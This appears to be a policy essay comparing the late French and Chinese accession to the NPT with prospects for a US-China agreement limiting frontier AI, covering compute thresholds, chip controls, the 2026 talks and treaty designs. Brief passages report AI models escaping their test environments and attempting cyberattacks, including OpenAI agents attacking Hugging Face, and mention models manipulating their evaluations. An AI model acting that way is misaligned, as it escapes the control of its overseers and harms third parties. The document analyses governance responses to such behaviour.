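France and China refused a treaty that already existed, but no treaty limits frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The United States and China, which lead the field, have therefore had nothing to join or refuse. By early December 2026 they had agreed to discuss AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to the American side, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. These agreements do not restrict the models that either country may build.

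### What the proposals would limit

Researchers have often proposed limiting training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips running continuously for 100 days at 10¹⁵ operations a second each would perform almost 9 × 10²⁶ operations.

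Lawmakers already use this measure to decide which companies have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a California law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Both laws let companies train above these thresholds, which a cap would forbid. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so the models allowed under a fixed cap would become more capable every year.

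The best-known American proposals of 2026 concern how fast AI improves. AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces the next models, and many people who work on them fear that this could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to check it. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These tools, which do not yet exist, would make it possible to slow down.

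In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for an AI slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes the company leaders' offers as commitments, but these are not legally binding.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined in more detail legislation for the leading laboratories. They would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block a dangerous training run. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture",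 meaning that established companies would write rules to suit themselves.

Amodei's waiting period would slow development without capping it. Someone would also have to decide when a model is "much stronger", which is harder to measure than compute. A law of this kind would bind American laboratories, so on its own it would not slow Chinese ones.

Governments could also limit access to chips, and the United States already does this to China.

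### What the two governments have said since 2025

The second Trump administration opposed international rules on AI from its first weeks. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in Paris, that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States declined to. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected every effort by international bodies to take central control of AI.

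The United States and China both endorsed the voluntary declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, but it put no limits on models. The same month, the United States voted against the UN General Assembly's appointment of a scientific panel on AI, although the panel can only assess evidence.

Trump's tone on the risks of AI softened in the autumn of 2026, but he did not endorse an international limit in any of the remarks cited here. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, the day he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad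 elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

China has taken almost the opposite position on international bodies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government suggested basing it in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, much as Beijing had complained of a nuclear monopoly in the 1960s. Xi repeated the proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

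China presented the organisation as a way to spread the technology to poorer countries and bring national rules and standards closer together, not as a way to cap training or slow development.

### Chips and technology

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips largely determine how much compute a country can use, so the restrictions are a kind of limit on frontier AI, though only the United States chose it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, from the second tier of Nvidia's range. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports him saying that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

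On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department closed much of a remaining gap in its export rules that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in data centres outside China. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved that evening.

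On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed controls on exporting know-how in 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, a report that AsiaOne carried that month, explains that the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use Chinese models through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

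These controls restrict what others can obtain without limiting each government's own laboratories. They may also make a joint limit harder to agree on. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls further, and generally agreed that this would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If China made all its own chips, it would have less to gain from a bargain over American ones.

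### How each government has held up a common regime

The United States has rejected international control of AI, even by a body with no power to limit anything. Its main reason is that it is ahead and wants to stay there. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Bessent argues on safety grounds that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

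Trump's remark about guardrails leaves room for a limit that holds both countries back equally, since the United States would not lose its lead under one. But the official accounts of his three meetings with Xi in 2026 do not suggest that he offered such a limit.

China's part in the delay is less visible because it supports international bodies and insists that humans must control AI, but it has offered no limit on its own laboratories. Its current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, in the translation Lonergan quotes. The government regards American chip controls as an attempt to hold China back, and it could easily see a treaty that caps compute the same way.

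China's models are also doing well abroad. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. This gives Beijing a commercial reason to avoid rules that would slow their release, though it does not mean the models are the most capable.

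The United States has opposed limits on frontier AI more openly than China has. It is unclear whether China would accept a cap if the United States changed its position, because nobody has yet tested China's support for international governance with a rule that would require it to give something up.

### The talks of September 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. By the time Xi was due in Washington in September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at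 the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

Around 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. The two men lead their countries' trade negotiations, and their agenda covered AI as well as tariffs and purchases. Lonergan reports that the Americans proposed a dialogue in which each government would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Sing Tao Daily (星島日報) reported in *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) that he also spoke of an emergency line and of reaching a shared view of the main dangers, such as AI agents that escape control.

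Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. Trump posted at the time that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, exactly where it was. The two governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel in nearly identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The White House wrote that a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" would next meet "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote that an "AI Dialogue" would next meet "in November". The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

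*China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Xinhua, 2026), the official Chinese list of outcomes, has two sentences on AI. The list also includes tariff cuts and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. In a separate account of the leaders' conversation, the Chinese government said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI "must be kept under human control".

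Yang, citing several press accounts, describes the incident channel as an open line between Bessent and He, with no permanent technical staff. Lonergan points out that neither the channel nor the dialogue has enforcement or verification, and that neither would restrain AI development or change the balance between the two countries. She classes them as confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps that rivals take to reduce the risk of misunderstanding, rather than arms control. That seems right, and nobody in either government has described them as more than that.

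### From Washington to Shenzhen

In early October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which listed three things Beijing wanted from the November round. The two sides should first agree how to classify risks, including what counts as a "major" one. They should settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to. They should also bring more countries into the discussion. Chinese officials had told the account that there was too little time in September for specifics. California state senator Jerry McNerney told it that Washington might move slowly and that his state could go first.

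The second subject would have strengthened the incident channel, since a duty to report, with consequences for silence, goes well beyond an open telephone line. Bessent's list was less demanding. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

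Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

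This would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other military decisions. But it depends on Bessent's account, because Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention military AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but neither Xinhua nor Bessent described one, so it is safer not to count it.

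It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue was held as a separate meeting. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri was still writing in Caixin about what the two sides should discuss next, and suggested the duties developers should have to meet before releasing a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to decide the future of their tariff truce.

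## What the two accessions suggest for AI, and where the comparison fails

France and China took more than twenty years to join a treaty that already had a text and more than a hundred members. Frontier AI has no such treaty, and the United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. The nuclear case is therefore little help in predicting when either of them would accept a limit on AI, but it is more useful as a guide to the terms they are likely to refuse.

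### Proposals modelled on the treaty

Belfield (2024) sets out the fullest plan for an AI version of the treaty in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international AI agency would check that each country regulates its largest training runs, much as the IAEA checks nuclear material. Under a separate agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules, which would give them a reason to take part. Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list with both civil and military uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

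*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. This draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also stop research that moves the field closer to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task.

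Only Belfield's plan has restrictions like the NPT's. It limits who can obtain the means of building frontier AI and lets certified countries keep training larger models under their own regulators. Scher and colleagues would stop even the leading countries from training larger models, whereas the NPT never stopped the five nuclear powers from building more weapons.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite large differences, partly because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is informative. Many people object to any such comparison, and Hatz lists their usual reasons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much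 of it, experts disagree about its risks, and nobody can predict its course.

The most serious objection is economic. Countries that renounced the bomb under the NPT kept their nuclear power stations, but a low ceiling on AI training would hold back a country's medicine, software and industry along with any weapons. A country would therefore probably want much more in return for accepting such a ceiling than the NPT's members got.

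### Second place

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it "permanently in second place". It concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that slows both countries. Chip controls are the obvious way to throttle it.

The nuclear record mostly supports the claim about second place. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study that Hatz reviews attributes this to a belief that the plan would cement American dominance. The NPT did not limit the recognised arsenals, so it did not raise this problem for China. China joined with far fewer warheads than the United States and has been free to build more since.

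The nearest counterexample is the 1996 test ban, which China signed although it had tested far less than the United States. But it signed only after finishing its last tests, and it has never ratified the treaty. A country that is behind may accept a limit once it has what it thinks it needs. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that China might reach that point in AI without catching up overall. It puts the United States at 14.3 million AI processors and China at 4.6 million, but argues that competing in AI, "much like nuclear deterrence", does not require parity. China needs about 100,000 chips in one place for one laboratory to match the largest American training runs, and it appears to have them.

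Whether a deal would fix China in second place also depends on how the deal is designed. If both countries froze their AI at its present level, the gap between them would remain. Under a ceiling on training compute, China could keep advancing until it reached the ceiling, and would probably close much of the gap. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead. Salib's objection therefore applies to a freeze. The main resistance to a ceiling would come from Washington, where officials want above all to stay ahead.

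The proposed threat has weaker support in the nuclear record. In the 1980s China refused to join the NPT even though it badly wanted American reactors. Threats and rewards worked better in the 1990s, but they won only promises about exports and an end to nuclear cooperation with Iran. Salib's threat would have to get China to limit its own laboratories. It would also have to be believable, but Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) describes American policy as undecided between trading chip controls away and enforcing them strictly, with a middle path more likely than either.

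Another proposal would not rank either country above the other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs instead of a limit on the speed of AI development. Examples are AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their evaluations. When a sign appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. But the leading country would usually meet the warning signs first, so it would also have to slow down first.

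The Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects a bargain in which the United States would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, the opposite of Salib's. It also thinks a grand bargain is unrealistic and undesirable. It prefers a narrower conversation about the most extreme risks, which it says both countries now take seriously.

Some writers question the American fear behind the argument. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the story that whoever first builds AI as capable as people wins everything. If they are right, Washington could safely offer China better terms than second place.

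### A cut-off date for AI

Article IX(3) of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state in one sentence, as any state that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. An AI version might read: "A frontier-AI state is one in which a developer trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations before 1 December 2026." Belfield calls 10²⁶ operations a standard threshold for extra scrutiny, and California's law uses it. The date has already passed, as the NPT's had when its drafters introduced it, so no government could rush to qualify.

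The United States would probably qualify, but this would be harder to prove than one might expect. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some used considerably fewer and that outsiders had generally guessed too high, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A few models may still have exceeded 10²⁶. A LessWrong commenter replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did. But companies usually keep these figures secret from competitors.

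China's position is less certain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model of 2025, which is one twenty-fifth of the threshold. Newer Chinese models may have crossed it. If none had, China would be in the position India has held under the NPT since 1974. Although China is the world's second AI power, it could join only as one of the countries that promise never to build what the leader has.

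Lowering the threshold changes who gets in.

| Training operations | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ | Probably, through its largest models | Uncertain |
| More than 10²⁵ | Yes, through GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ in Belfield's figures | DeepSeek-R1 falls short; newer models may qualify |
| More than 10²⁴ | Yes, through gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴ in the estimates Scher and colleagues use | Yes, through DeepSeek-R1 |

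A negotiator who wanted to include China could therefore set the threshold at 10²⁴ and be fairly sure of the result. That would mean choosing the members first and then a number to fit them. The NPT's drafters also knew which five countries their cutoff date would recognize as nuclear-weapon states, but nobody disputed that those countries had tested nuclear weapons.

Setting a future date would not solve the problem either. A hundred thousand chips, each running at 10¹⁵ operations a second without a break, would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. China appears to have that many chips, so it and any other country with a similar stock could qualify within two weeks of deciding to, whereas France needed years to produce its bomb.

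The threshold would also lose its meaning over time. A nuclear device from 1964 is still a nuclear device, but a count of operations measures how much computing a developer used and only indirectly what the model can do. McCandlish attributes much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and warns that a 10²⁶ threshold on its own could miss capable models. A country that had promised to stay below the threshold could eventually build a model as strong as the best of 2026 without breaking its promise. Belfield anticipated this in 2024, writing that his plans would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly.

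A definition could instead be based on a measurement of the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss also leaves out the second stage, in which a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

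All this assumes that governments would want to be on the list. Under the NPT they had reason to, because the listed countries kept their weapons. If an AI treaty capped only the listed countries, a government would do better to stay off the list, and could use a statement like Kaplan's to argue that the cap did not apply to it.

### Who would write the treaty

Washington and Moscow wrote most of the NPT, while France and China, the two weaker nuclear powers that stayed out, had no part in drafting it. China now ranks second in AI, so it could help write an AI treaty, as the Soviet Union did with the NPT, or it could again face one written by others.

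Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, China would help write the agreement. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs it, and other countries would join later. Belfield's plans give China a less central role. He wants the United States and its allies to train the most advanced models together, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases.

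The French case counts against the second approach. Before a full text existed, France refused a treaty that favoured it, mainly because two other governments were writing it. China objected partly for the same reason in the 1960s. If the United States and its allies wrote an AI treaty and then invited China to sign, generous terms might not be enough to persuade it.

But Chinese officials may not want the Soviet part either. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a Townhall opinion column, describes a meeting in Beijing where its writer told a counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart answered. This was one remark in one meeting, but it suggests that Chinese listeners may associate arms control with the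 Soviet collapse, while Americans tend to remember it as a success for both sides.

If the United States and China wrote the text together, some other country would have the same complaint France had. Britain, France, Japan and India all have some capacity in AI and would have no seat on a council of two. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to draw in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, imposing sanctions. France would have gained similar benefits by signing in 1968, but declined. One arrangement from the nuclear field might help. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology. This gives technically strong countries a say whether or not they have nuclear weapons.

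### If a leading country stayed out

The NPT took effect and worked fairly well without France and China, because it mainly bound countries that had no nuclear weapons. A halt to frontier AI would bind the countries leading its development, so it would matter far more if one of them stayed out.

Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

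*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of an AI pause, gives a reason to expect that a follower would need a little longer than its original lag to catch up with a leader that halts. The follower advances through its own research, at a speed *a*, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*, the follower needs ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months to catch up, where *u* = *δG*/*a* is the ratio of its progress from learning to its progress from its own research at that moment. Catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes.

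Gan uses another group's scenario, in which a rival six months behind the leader needs twelve months to catch up after the leader halts. For catching up to take twice as long as the lag, *u* must be about 3.9, which means that around 80 per cent of the rival's progress had been coming from the leader. Gan's fuller version, in which research speeds up, gives 81 per cent. Gan therefore assumes the twelve months and derives only the share of progress that came from the leader. If the rival had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

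In the same model, a leader that halts alone for a year reduces the risk of catastrophe almost as much as a joint halt would. The risk is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if only the leader halts for a year, and 27 per cent if both do. These figures depend heavily on an assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced AI ends the danger from the other. Even so, they suggest that a leading state could start a halt without its rival but not continue it for long, because the rival passes it after a year. The NPT ran for twenty-two years without France and China, and neither overtook the leading nuclear powers.

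Even an agreement to stop AI from spreading, like Belfield's chip agreement, would be weakened if China stayed out. China's sales of uranium and heavy water undercut stricter exporters in the 1980s, and the problem would be worse with AI because nobody has to ship anything. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and that the strongest open-weight model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A country that could not buy advanced chips could still use a model like that.

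### Promising without joining

In 1968 France promised to behave as the treaty's members did without joining it. A similar pledge on AI is tempting because a government can make one immediately. France gave up little by making its pledge. The pledge reassured the treaty's sponsors and made it easier for France to join later, but France alone judged whether it had kept its word.

France's pledge worked as well as it did because the treaty's members had accepted a text to which anyone could compare French conduct. An AI pledge would have no such text, so it would have to state for itself which models it covered, how large a training run it allowed and for how long. It would also need an outside judge. China's 1984 promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons had no such judge, and American officials soon became suspicious about China's dealings with Pakistan.

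Joining a treaty would not by itself solve this. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues note that the convention has no formal inspection process.

The promise itself would also be harder. France promised not to give nuclear weapons to others, and its own weapons programme continued unchanged. A government that pledged to limit its AI would be restraining its own laboratories while its rival's carried on, and Wagman argues that such restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is bound too. The pledge would therefore have to be conditional or short. The leader could promise to hold back for some months and to extend the pause only if the other side matched it, which is about as much as Gan's figures allow.

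China could more easily promise not to train any model larger than the largest American one. This would restrict it little while it is behind, much as its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first did in 1964. The promise would be weak evidence of China's intentions, but it would give other governments a specific commitment to hold China to later, when it had become harder to keep.

### Twenty-four years

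The United States and the Soviet Union took about three years to get from the first draft of the NPT to a treaty open for signature. France and China then waited more than twenty years to join. They could wait because the treaty would still recognize them as nuclear-weapon states whenever they joined, and the other members could accept the delay because the treaty worked without them.

Neither holds for AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months. The NPT's Review Conferences are five years apart, which is more than eight times as long as the lead a treaty would have to manage. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, observe that most institutions, including governments, already cannot keep up with AI.

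An agreement to pause AI development would weaken over time even if both countries joined on the first day. In Gan's model both countries stop improving their AI but keep acquiring chips, so a country that broke the agreement would advance faster the later it did so. A follower that cheated at the start would need twelve months to reach the leader's frozen level, compared with 8.6 months if it cheated after one year and 5.7 if it cheated after two. With the losses and gains that Gan assigns to each side, the pause stops being worth keeping after about nineteen months. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Epoch AI finds that new capacity is doubling about every nine, so the pause would weaken somewhat more slowly. The NPT, by contrast, gained members over time and became harder to stay out of.

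Finke suggests a treaty for these conditions in which the signatories, which he takes to be the NATO countries and China, would cap training compute for a fixed period. At the start they would set up an organisation to decide what would make it safe to raise the cap. Any member could leave in extraordinary circumstances, as under Article X of the NPT, but on four months' notice instead of three. He chose four months because the fastest completion of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would need enough warning to stay ahead of a country building one. The NPT can have a shorter notice period, even though AI is the faster technology, because a country that leaves the NPT does not change the position of the United States or Russia much in three months.

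The nuclear record contains one argument for starting early with limited inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems had weaker predecessors. IAEA inspections covered only research reactors before they covered every nuclear facility in a country, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. But these steps took years, and a fixed-term AI agreement might expire before anyone had built a stronger inspection system.

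### What would move governments

Diplomatic isolation did more than the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme to bring France and China into the treaty. The discovery instead changed the inspections. Baker writes that Iraq came close to building a bomb despite them, and that this drove policymakers to strengthen them greatly.

So the failure of nuclear controls in Iraq led to better controls, but a government joined the treaty because it was uncomfortable about its standing. The AI incidents of 2026 resemble the Iraqi case because they were failures of control. Salib describes several cases in which powerful unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. In the best known, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Wagman writes that it had been reasonable to suspect AI companies of asking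 for a slowdown out of self-interest, but that this suspicion is now much harder to believe.

The incidents have had some effect on governments. Fears of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September talks, but neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to limit its own models. The Center for American Progress had warned before the talks that key groups might not engage with the idea of slowing down until one of the two governments treated it as a priority, or at least a possibility.

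In 1991, France and China faced diplomatic pressure because almost every country they cared about had joined the treaty, and each could see that it might soon be the last holdout. No government faces that pressure over AI, because other countries have not accepted any limit. An incident much worse than the one in July might frighten both governments into negotiating. Hatz cites a study of the years after 1945, when the shock of the atomic bomb led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive, but governments did not agree on international control.

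The Hugging Face attack in July exposed a gap in existing rules, much as Iraq did. McCandlish says the attack fell outside regulation because the rules relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, before the attack, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Lowering the threshold would improve American law, but it would not give China a reason to adopt the same limit.
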